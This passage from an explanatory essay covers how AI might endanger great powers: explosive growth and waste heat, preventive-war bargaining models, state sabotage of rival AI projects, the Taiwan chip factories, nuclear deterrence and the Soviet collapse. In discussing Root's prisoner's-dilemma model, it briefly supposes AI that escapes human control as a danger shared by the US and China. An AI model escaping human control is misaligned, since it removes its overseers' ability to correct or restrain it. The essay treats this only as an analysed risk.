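All these estimates assume that AI changes the economy fairly gradually. If growth became several times faster and energy use kept pace, the limits on growth would be physical. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first powers a car, a furnace or a computer chip. This heat hardly affects the world's climate at present, because people use about 20 terawatts while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight.

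One per cent of that sunlight is about 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times what people use now. At a growth rate g, energy use reaches that level after

ln(60) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. At 30 per cent a year, this is 4.09 ÷ 0.262, or about 16 years.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to reach 0.1% of absorbed sunlight | Years to reach 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90 | 207 |
| 10% | 19 | 43 |
| 30% | 7 | 16 |
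| 100% | 3 | 6 |

An extra 1,200 terawatts would heat the Earth about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air now does. By the usual estimates of how the climate responds, it would eventually add nearly 2°C to the warming from greenhouse gases. After nine more years of 30 per cent growth, waste heat would equal 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight, and farming could not survive. If the energy came from today's mix of fuels, emissions would do harm sooner, because they would nearly quadruple in the first five years.

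Solar power would avoid most of the extra heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But supplying 1,200 terawatts with today's panels would take roughly a fifth of the world's land, competing with farms and forests. Companies could also become more efficient or move some industry into space. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year while output grew by 30, the limit would be 29 years away instead of 16.

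Economists disagree about whether such growth is possible. Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), took seriously the chance of growth reaching 30 per cent a year this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), though they thought high confidence was unwarranted. Today a richer economy does not quickly produce more workers, but if machines could do all the work, companies could use their profits to build more machines, whose profits would pay for still more.

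By a rough calculation, investment alone could not sustain growth of 30 per cent a year. The machines, buildings and other capital in a rich country are worth about three years of output. If owners reinvested everything the economy produced, leaving nothing to consume, the capital stock would grow by a third each year, or by somewhat less than 30 per cent after wear and tear. Machines would also have to become much more productive, which Davidson expects AI-driven research to bring about.

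In the fastest version of Critch's story, each automated factory builds five more every day. One factory would become more than 60 million in ten days if materials lasted. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7 per cent over a decade. That now looks too low, because it relied on the limited tasks that early chatbots could help with. A more durable reason to doubt rapid growth is that slow tasks hold back fast ones. If AI made half the work of building a power station instant but left the other half unchanged, the station would still take half as long as before to finish, however capable the AI became. Shortages of turbines and transformers suggest that energy supply has many such slow steps. Robots that could make turbines and install power lines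 would remove many of these delays, but nobody has yet shown robots doing this work at scale.

Energy use is still growing far too slowly to cause a heat problem. Even if data centres' energy use kept growing at 17 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, it would take about 64 years to reach 1,200 terawatts.

### Which costs could threaten a state

Electricity shortages are the most immediate danger, and South Africa gives some idea of how much a state can endure. Its national power company cut off customers in rotation on most days of 2023 because of corruption and old, poorly maintained power stations. The cuts damaged the economy, and in 2024 the governing party lost its parliamentary majority for the first time since apartheid ended. The party then formed a coalition, and the state survived. The United States and China could cut off data centres long before homes and factories faced shortages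 on that scale.

AI's current water use and emissions are too small to bring down a great power by themselves. The emissions add slightly to climate change, which comes mostly from other industries. A small country that attracts many data centres could face a serious electricity shortage, but it could refuse to connect more, as Ireland's grid operator did for several years around Dublin.

Several years of growth near 30 per cent a year would be far more dangerous, because the warning would come late. Energy use would double about every two and a half years. Eight years before waste heat reached 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, it would therefore be only about an eighth of 1 per cent. A government could cap energy use in time, but heat would spread across borders, and a country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals without preventing much of the harm.

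## War between great powers over AI

Fear of falling behind a rival can also lead to war. The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote that Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BCE because Sparta feared Athens' growing power. Some researchers now worry that the United States or China could become just as afraid if the other seemed close to AGI.

### Rising and ruling powers

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski turned this idea into a general theory in *World Politics* (1958). According to his power transition theory, peace is most secure when one state is clearly the strongest, and war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on the leading powers since 1860 in *The War Ledger* (1980). They found major wars only in periods when one power was overtaking another, and in only about half of those periods. However,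 their test covered only a handful of wars. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI well because AI could affect all three of its sources of state power: population, economy and political capacity.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the idea famous with *Destined for War* (2017). He lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The exceptions include the Cold War and Britain's acceptance of American power in the early twentieth century.

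Critics object mainly to Allison's choice of cases. Japan is on his list, but its economy was only about a fifth the size of America's when it attacked the United States in 1941, so it was hardly about to take America's place. The historian Donald Kagan doubted even the original case, because he thought Athens had stopped growing stronger some years before the war. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino argue in *Lost in Transition* (2009) that power transitions have been rare and have more often resulted from wars than caused them. Twelve of Allison's 14 older cases ended in war, but neither of the two since 1945 did, so "twelve out of sixteen" is a poor guide to the odds for the United States and China.

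Hal Brands and Michael Beckley suggest in *Danger Zone* (2022) that the most dangerous state is one that has stopped rising and expects to decline. This description fits Japan in 1941 much better.

### Why a state might fight now

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both do better by settling on terms close to the likely outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fail to settle. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. This lack of trust leads to preventive wars, which a state begins because it expects to be weaker later.

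Suppose states A and B share a prize worth 1 in every period. If A goes to war now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize from then on. War lowers A's payoff by 0.1 per period, so war now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period on average. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the present period makes up a tenth of the total value and all later periods make up the rest.

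If A keeps the peace, the most B can do now is to let A have the whole prize for one period. After that B is stronger, and it will offer A only what A could get by fighting at that point. Peace is therefore worth at most

0.1 + 0.9 × (A's later chance of winning − 0.1)

The table shows what A should do as its prospects and the cost of war change. A's later share cannot fall below zero.

| A's later chance of winning | Cost of war to A | War now | Peace, at most | Does A attack? |
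| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |

In every row, some deal would leave both sides better off than fighting now. If war also reduces B's payoff by 0.1, a permanent split of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B would be such a deal. But once A's chance of winning has dropped to 0.2, B could get 0.7 by going to war, so it would no longer accept 0.45. A knows this and attacks before its chance of winning falls. Fearon points out that A may do so even if it never expects B to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger.

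Nuclear weapons might raise the cost of war to 0.55, as in the last row, and A then prefers peace however weak it expects to become. If the cost rises only to 0.4, A still attacks, which helps explain why great powers fought ruinous wars before 1945.

Peace is hard to maintain in the example because B, once stronger, keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. When war costs 0.1, a fall of only six percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough to make A attack. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state keeps the savings instead. If war destroys a share d of the prize and both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more than d ÷ (1 − d). For a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the prize, no fall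 is large enough. In both versions, large and sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous.

Germany in 1914 is the standard example. Its leaders saw the Russian army growing and feared that Russia would soon be able to push harder in the Balkans, which could break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline made them willing to risk a war more than it made them want one. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that such fear is rarely enough to cause a war by itself.

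### How AI could shift the balance

Russia's army took years to grow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that AI could shift power much faster if it began to improve itself. A country with far more capable AI might escape nuclear retaliation by finding its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a nearly perfect missile defence. A rival that saw this coming would be in the same position as state A when its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

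A lead in AI is also hard to measure. Governments can count missiles from satellite photographs, but these don't show the abilities of a model on a company's servers. Rendall and colleagues think both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win. Similarly, before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not prove its strength without revealing its plans, so Russia refused to compromise and lost the war. A country with a powerful new cyberweapon would have the same difficulty, since showing how it works would let the other side fix the weakness it exploits.

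RAND, an American research institute, and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania asked six experts what this uncertainty would do. Their answers, collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), are very different. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, unclear period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will misjudge one another. She would prefer faster progress that rivals could observe. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, and think doubts about how long any lead would last will discourage drastic action.

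Uncertainty probably has opposite effects on the two causes of war that Fearon describes. A state that can't tell whether it is falling behind has less reason to start a preventive war, but it is more likely to overestimate its chances in an ordinary dispute. Kreps's remedy also has a drawback, because a rival that could watch a country approach AGI would know when to strike.

Beliefs about AI could matter as much as AI itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis exercise in which participants advised an American president. They learned that China had begun a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to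 humanity were more willing to seek an understanding with China. Exercises like this are a weak guide to what real leaders would do, but they suggest that official claims about "winning", such as President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), could be dangerous.

China may not see the race this way. Rendall and colleagues find that it does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, suggests that China might be content to let American companies build it first and then copy them. In that case, China would have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them.

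A leading country could also try to reassure its rivals. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. Sharing AI technology might be a modern equivalent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to dominate them. It concludes that this would be very hard if they were already sure that it would, but that smaller steps could keep a rival that was only worried from attacking.

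### Sabotage of AI projects

A country that feared a rival's progress in AI could try to slow it down without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of such interference to deter states from trying to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one country seemed close to superintelligence, they argue, others would sabotage the project in secret, then launch cyberattacks on it, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

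*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that for such deterrence to be stable, each country needs to be able to see what the other is building and disrupt it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that countries also need clear rules about escalation, and should build data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

Sabotage of nuclear programmes is the closest precedent. In 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant that supplied heavy water to German scientists. From about 2009, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with it in 2026. Sabotage delayed Iran's programme but did not prevent a war.

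Neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The record between stronger powers is more reassuring. In 1963 and 1964, when China had no bomb and the United States had thousands, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. The United States also had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme.

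Mueller thinks small attacks are the hardest to prevent. A government might not know who had damaged its data centre, and few people would believe a threat to start a major war over it. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is behind, because it would accept losing its own weaker AI project to destroy the leader's. But small attacks do less damage, and the United States has many data centres spread among several companies.

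Better defences could make the situation worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became secure against spies and hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. The United States therefore must choose between protecting its data centres so well that an attack looks pointless and leaving them exposed enough to reassure China.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the AI rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round both choose sabotage. The rivalry gets worse when the model allows for repeated rounds, AI "wonder weapons" or a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers to both countries,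 such as AI that escapes human control or reaches terrorists. As with any such model, the results depend on the payoffs Root assigns. They don't establish how leaders would weigh a shared danger against the fear of losing.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

China's best target may be the Taiwanese company TSMC rather than anything in the United States. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and American AI companies depend on them. Ferguson argued in June 2026 that China might soon try to take control of the company. The American firm Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and China had nothing comparable. Ferguson reasoned that the longer China waited, the more it would risk an American cyberattack, and that the war with Iran had used up many of the weapons the United States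 would need to defend Taiwan.

Ferguson takes up a suggestion by the historian Eyck Freymann that China, instead of invading Taiwan, could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. The United States would then have to accept the claim or use force against what looked like a tax inspection.

TSMC resembles the kind of territory that Fearon and Powell consider especially likely to cause war, because whoever holds it becomes stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Powell shows that states can usually bargain over such territory if they can hand it over in small pieces that each change the balance of power only slightly. Control of the world's most advanced chip factories is hard to divide this way.

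Yet China might gain few chips by seizing the factories. They need machines and spare parts from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States. Ferguson doubts that ASML would enforce an American ban, or that the United States would carry out old threats to destroy the factories, since they give it such a large advantage in computing power. But the United States would lose that advantage once China controlled them, and would then have more reason to disable them. China is more likely to succeed in depriving the United States of chips than in getting them for itself, which could be reason enough to seize the factories if it mainly fears American progress.

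Mueller compares China's possible desperation to Japan's in 1941. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer, and the Japanese navy had enough for perhaps two years. American limits on chip exports are much less severe, because China can make less advanced chips itself and its ships and factories don't need the best ones. China also claimed Taiwan long before anyone wanted Taiwanese chips, so AI would probably affect when China acted more than whether it wanted the island.

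Published estimates of the cost of a conflict vary widely. Bloomberg Economics (2024) considered both a blockade and a war that drew in the United States. The Institute for Economics and Peace (2023) and the Rhodium Group (2022) looked only at a blockade. RAND's *War with China* (2016) estimated the effect of a severe year-long war between the United States and China, wherever it began.

| Estimate | Scenario | Cost to the world | Cost to China | Cost to the United States |
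| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg Economics | War, first year | About $10 trillion, or 10% of output | 17% of GDP | 7% of GDP |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, first year | 5% of output | 9% of GDP | 3% of GDP |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade, first year | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of output | | |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk | | |
| RAND | Severe war lasting a year | | 25–35% of GDP | 5–10% of GDP |

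The Rhodium Group's figure leaves out many knock-on effects, and all of the estimates predate most of the AI boom. A loss of chips would do more harm now because so much American investment depends on them. Even these estimates imply that a war would cost the United States more than the 2008 crisis did. China could suffer a slump as deep as America's in the 1930s.

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could also fail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated one 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). China failed to take the island in most runs, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and thousands of people within weeks. None of the runs included nuclear weapons.

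### Whether nuclear deterrence would last

In the example, peace holds when war would be destructive enough, so the chance of peace depends largely on whether AI could make a nuclear war winnable. Fearon, who also wrote an essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks this is very unlikely. A successful first strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. However well an AI reasoned, it would lack the information to calculate the odds reliably.

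The defender could also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and choosing its actions at random to make them unpredictable. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, and China could use Qinghai Lake. Even a perfect missile defence would not make a country safe, because an enemy might smuggle in bombs by sea.

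Nuclear weapons also make economic strength less useful in war. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear powers could still fight each other, and Fearon compares a crisis between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of disaster. The side that cares more may win, and over Taiwan that could well be China.

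AI would probably change conventional forces gradually too. A better drone design doesn't help much until factories can build the drone and soldiers have learned to fight with it. A slow shift gives rivals time to adapt, and in the bargaining models it leaves less reason to attack first. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because they need no factories. But a lead in cyberweapons may not last long. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

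Fearon's argument is persuasive about deliberate attacks, but less so about crises. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch. AI may also leave them less time to think, and a weaker state might let machines decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, often called Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Mueller replies, correctly, that history contains no good examples of wars that began by accident, but people made the decisions in past crises.

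Given these uncertainties, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI rather than on winning the race. It recommends making American AI harder to disable and preparing for rivals' AI weapons. These measures would still be useful if AI progressed slowly, unlike an attack on Chinese data centres.

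### How often war has destroyed great powers

War used to end states often. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal calculates in *State Death* (2007) that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so a long occupation can qualify. Most of these states were small, and those between two rivals were in particular danger. Korea, for example, lost its independence to Japan after Japan defeated China and Russia. Violent state death has become rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States helped to enforce.

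Great powers have been much harder to destroy. They fought one another in the Crimea in the 1850s, in Italy in 1859, in Germany in 1866, in France in 1870–71 and in Manchuria in 1904–05. The French emperor lost his throne and Russia had a revolution in 1905, but no great power ceased to exist.

Four of the nine great powers in 1914, counting the Ottoman Empire, lost their regimes during the First World War or soon afterwards. Four of the seven great powers in 1939 (Germany, Japan, Italy and France) lost theirs during the Second World War.

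| Great power | What war did to it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, 1917 | Two revolutions, then civil war | The Soviet Union recovered most of the territory |
| Austria-Hungary, 1918 | Broke up | Nobody restored it |
| Germany, 1918 | Lost its monarchy and about an eighth of its territory | A great power again within 20 years |
| Ottoman Empire, 1918–22 | Lost its Arab provinces, then its sultan | Turkey, a much smaller state |
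| France, 1940 | Defeat and occupation | Restored in 1944 by its allies and its own resistance |
| Italy, 1943 | Lost its dictator and became a battlefield | A republic without great-power rank |
| Germany, 1945 | Occupation and division | Two states until 1990 |
| Japan, 1945 | Lost its empire; occupation until 1952 | A rich state with limited armed forces |

Losing a world war has therefore been far more dangerous to a great power than a financial crash, a drought or a heavy debt. But only Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire disappeared for good. Most of the other defeated powers kept their officials, language and core territory, and several were rich again within a generation. Some winners also lost rank, as Britain did after 1945.

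A conventional war over Taiwan would probably resemble the limited wars of the nineteenth century more than the world wars, since neither the United States nor China could safely try to occupy the other. Defeat might bring down a Chinese leader or end America's dominance in Asia, but both countries would still exist. A nuclear war could do much more damage. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and starve more than five billion people. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but its arsenal of more than 600 is enough to destroy every large American city.

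## How crises combine, and what ended the Soviet Union

Russia's monarchy survived a lost war and a revolution in 1905, when most of the army stayed loyal. It fell within about a week in early 1917, when Russia was doing badly in a much larger war, the capital was short of bread, and its garrison joined the crowds.

Several shocks at once do more harm than the same shocks decades apart, because a state has to meet all of them with one treasury and one army. Grain it hands out in a drought cannot feed its soldiers the following year. One shock can also make others more likely, which starts a cascade.

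Suppose a financial crash, a wave of riots and a war each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in any decade. If they are independent, the chance of all three in the same decade is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If a crash raises the chance of each of the others to 50 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. The chance of at least one such decade in a century is then about 22 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the events are independent.

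This can happen even if riots and war do not become more common overall. The chance of each still averages 10 per cent per decade if it falls to about 5.6 per cent in decades without a crash.

| Shocks in the same decade | Independent shocks | Linked shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| One | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Two | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.5% |

With linked shocks, quiet decades are more common and so are disastrous ones. A long calm is therefore weak evidence of safety.

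### Simultaneous failure

In *Synchronous failure* (2015), the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, Walker and nine other researchers argue that three long trends are multiplying such links. The world economy has become very large compared with the natural systems it depends on. Goods, money and information travel faster through denser networks. People in different countries also increasingly use the same crops, technologies and financial methods, so they have the same weaknesses.

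In this theory, stresses build up slowly until they exceed a society's capacity to cope, and then the society changes abruptly. The failure may spread through networks and combine with failures elsewhere. Dense networks can also help a damaged region recover by letting it get supplies from its neighbours, though they will have little to spare if every region is in trouble at once.

Stresses can combine in two ways. If they add up, any one of them can cause a breakdown once it is large enough. If they multiply, each is necessary, just as an outbreak of malaria needs both the parasite and mosquitoes. Turchin's index of political stress multiplies them. If this is right, governments could prevent a crisis by removing any one of its causes.

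The main example in *Synchronous failure* is 2008, when oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 by the middle of the year. In June American petrol passed $4 a gallon. Many homeowners on the edges of cities in California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida drove two hours or more to work, and some could no longer afford both petrol and their mortgage. Defaults rose, mortgage-backed securities lost value, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. World trade then collapsed, and oil fell below $50. Expensive oil had also raised the cost of growing food, and several countries banned food exports. The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008.

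Oil is a doubtful trigger for the financial crisis, though. American house prices had peaked in 2006, and another investment bank, Bear Stearns, needed a rescue in March 2008. Petrol prices more likely worsened a crisis that had already begun. Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that researchers disagree about the trigger.

Homer-Dixon and others have since developed the theory under the name "polycrisis", meaning crises in several global systems that make one another worse. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted supplies of energy and food while governments were still paying for the Covid-19 pandemic.

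Critics call polycrisis a buzzword, and the idea is hard to test. Nearly every crisis has some connection with another, and researchers have not agreed on how much harm counts as a polycrisis or where one global system ends and the next begins. A state's capacity to cope is even harder to measure. Researchers would need to measure it in advance, because in hindsight any state that broke down seems to have had too little.

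### Grain, oil and foreign loans

The Soviet Union is the best modern case for studying how crises combine, because it was a superpower that ended without a great war. *Armageddon Averted* (Schwarz, 2002) quotes Paul Kennedy, who wrote shortly before the Soviet Union ended that no overextended multinational empire had ever withdrawn to its ethnic core without first losing a great war.

Yegor Gaidar's *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) explains the Soviet Union's end through grain and oil. Gaidar, an economist, was Russia's acting prime minister in 1992. Stalin's seizure of peasants' land had badly damaged farming. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the state collected about 65 million tonnes of grain a year, while the cities grew by 80 million people. In 1963 the state had to buy 12 million tonnes abroad, which used up a third of its gold reserves. Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the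 country came to pay for imported food with oil and gas. Oil output in western Siberia grew twelvefold from 1970 to 1982.

In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting oil production to support the price, and the price collapsed. Gaidar estimates that the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year. It could have made its Eastern European allies pay for oil in hard currency, cut food imports or shrunk its arms industry, but its leaders thought each of these too dangerous. They borrowed abroad instead. In 1989 they tried to assemble 300 banks for a large loan, but only five agreed.

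That left Western governments. Gaidar says Gorbachev needed $100 billion, and they were unlikely to lend it if Soviet troops were shooting protesters. Moscow had always controlled Eastern Europe through the threat of tanks. Once Poles and others realised that the tanks would not come, the communist governments there fell within months. Cheap oil had led to debt, and debt had made it harder for Moscow to use force, the kind of cascade that Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe.

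Older weaknesses had left the Soviet Union with little capacity to absorb such a shock. By Western estimates, economic growth had slowed from about 5 per cent a year in the late 1960s to about 2 per cent in the early 1980s, and the armed forces took perhaps 15 per cent of output, more than twice the American share. Gaidar argues that this spending left too little for productive investment. But *Collapse of an Empire*, City Journal's review of his book, criticises him for leaving out everything except economics.

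This is a good objection, because countries often run out of money without breaking up. In a study of 69 countries between 1900 and 2011, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff found that 46 per cent had at least one sovereign debt crisis and 94 per cent had a period of runaway inflation. The political scientist Mark Beissinger points out that fewer than 7 per cent of such cases led to a coup attempt or a mass revolt (2023, in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*). Cheap oil also hurt Mexico, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia itself, but none of them broke up.

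### Reform and the republics

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. His economic reforms, known as perestroika, gave state enterprises some independence. But the enterprises could not dismiss workers or include all their costs in their prices, according to a review by Jody Lipford for the Independent Institute. Under glasnost, or openness, people could read about Stalin's crimes and complain in public about shortages. Gorbachev also allowed competitive elections for a national parliament in 1989 and for the parliaments of the fifteen republics in 1990.

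These elections gave nationalists a share of government. In June 1990 the Russian republic's parliament declared sovereignty by 907 votes to 13, which Beissinger considers probably the most important turning point. By then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova were openly trying to leave the Soviet Union. Communist officials in other republics began to think they would do better as leaders of new countries than as Moscow's deputies.

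The dissident Andrei Amalrik had foreseen this kind of elite defection around 1970. He expected it to start in the Baltic region, the Caucasus and Ukraine and then spread to Central Asia. Democracy Digest's *How great powers fall apart* calls this order "exactly correct".

A comparison with other communist countries supports Beissinger's emphasis on nationalism. Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which like the Soviet Union consisted of national republics, also broke up. Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which had no such republics, kept their borders when their regimes changed.

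In August 1991 hardliners from the army and the KGB, the security police, detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. They gave up within three days, and their failure ended the union. About 70 per cent of Ukrainian voters had supported keeping a reformed Soviet Union that March, but more than 90 per cent voted for independence in December. Between the two votes, the Soviet foreign-trade bank told the leadership that the state had no money left.

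### Decay or decisions

The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet Union was still "lethargically stable" in 1985. It had fallen far behind the West, but it faced no revolt and could have carried on for years. Kotkin thinks it fell because Gorbachev, who believed in socialism, tried to reform a system that could not survive reform. The state justified itself by claiming to be better than capitalism, so admitting its failures removed its reason to exist. As belief faded, officials began taking state property for themselves.

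Schwarz thinks Kotkin's most valuable point is that a peaceful end was "hardly preordained". Soviet leaders still had a huge army and thousands of nuclear weapons, and they could have fought to keep power. Anderson (2002), in *Decline and Fall*, accepts much of Kotkin's account but doubts that idealism was the main motive. He thinks the elite were mostly trying to save themselves.

Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) gives decisions even more weight. According to The Hub's *Review of Collapse*, Zubok mainly blames Gorbachev and rejects the view that a failing economy or strong independence movements brought the country down. Beissinger summarises Zubok's causes as the personalities of Gorbachev and his rival Boris Yeltsin, the dismantling of the Communist Party's apparatus, and economic reforms that set off a financial crisis.

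Kotkin and Zubok agree that Gorbachev's choices turned a weak state into a collapsing one, but they disagree about whether he had better choices. Kotkin thinks any serious reform would have exposed the same flaws. Zubok suggests that several plans could have saved the country, including one that an earlier leader, Yuri Andropov, considered in 1983. Beissinger finds little evidence that any of them would have worked, since every country that left central planning suffered severe disruption.

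Cuba and North Korea show how much can depend on a government's decisions. Both lost Soviet support around 1991 and went through worse shortages than the Soviet Union had, including a famine in North Korea that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Neither government allowed competitive elections, and both are still in power. China freed much of its economy but sent troops against protesters in 1989. Beissinger argues, however, that China's reforms had advantages the Soviet Union lacked, such as a population that was 80 per cent rural and a tradition of family farming. The Soviet Union also had fifteen republics with their own parliaments, which none of these three countries had.

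The best explanation combines the two views. Debt, poor farming and the national republics made the Soviet Union vulnerable, but Gorbachev's decisions between 1987 and 1990 determined when it fell and how peacefully. Beissinger believes nobody could have held it together by early 1991, but Ukraine's change of mind suggests that a smaller and looser union was still possible until the coup.

The United States and China are much less likely to break up in this way. Russians made up only about half the Soviet population in 1989, whereas more than 90 per cent of China's people are Han Chinese. American states have their own governments, but no state has an independence movement with mass support. A financial crisis or a failed reform could still bring down a government in either country.

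### A prediction that came true

*Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) found that most Western experts, on the left and the right, had thought the Soviet system could hardly break down from within. In 1980 the sociologist Randall Collins wrote an essay predicting that the Soviet Union would break up, but academic journals were reluctant to publish it.

Collins based the forecast on a general theory of how empires expand and fail, which *AI and Social Theory* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2021) summarises. States with plenty of resources and few enemies on their borders tend to win wars and gain territory. As they expand, they have to supply armies farther from home and defend themselves on more sides. The strain eventually discredits the government, and the state breaks down. Collins thought the Soviet Union had already reached its limit.

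Much of this proved right. Collins expected Moscow to lose the Baltic region, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia once its central power broke down. He also noticed that even privileged Soviet citizens no longer believed in communism. But the published version, *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986), assumes that borders almost always change through war, including civil war. Several former republics fought wars, but the union ended without one. It also ended sooner than Collins expected, if *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) is right that he was looking 30 to 50 years ahead.

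Tsirel considers military overextension important but gives more weight to communism's failure to outproduce capitalism, which Marxist theory had promised it would do. The sociologist Stephen Sanderson (1995) wrote on an academic mailing list that Collins may simply have been lucky, a possibility that one correct prediction cannot rule out.

Collins has since predicted that capitalism will collapse because machines will put at least half the workforce out of work. Tsirel treats this more as a warning than a forecast, partly because the prediction leaves out work that depends on personal contact, such as medicine.

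### Links that AI could tighten

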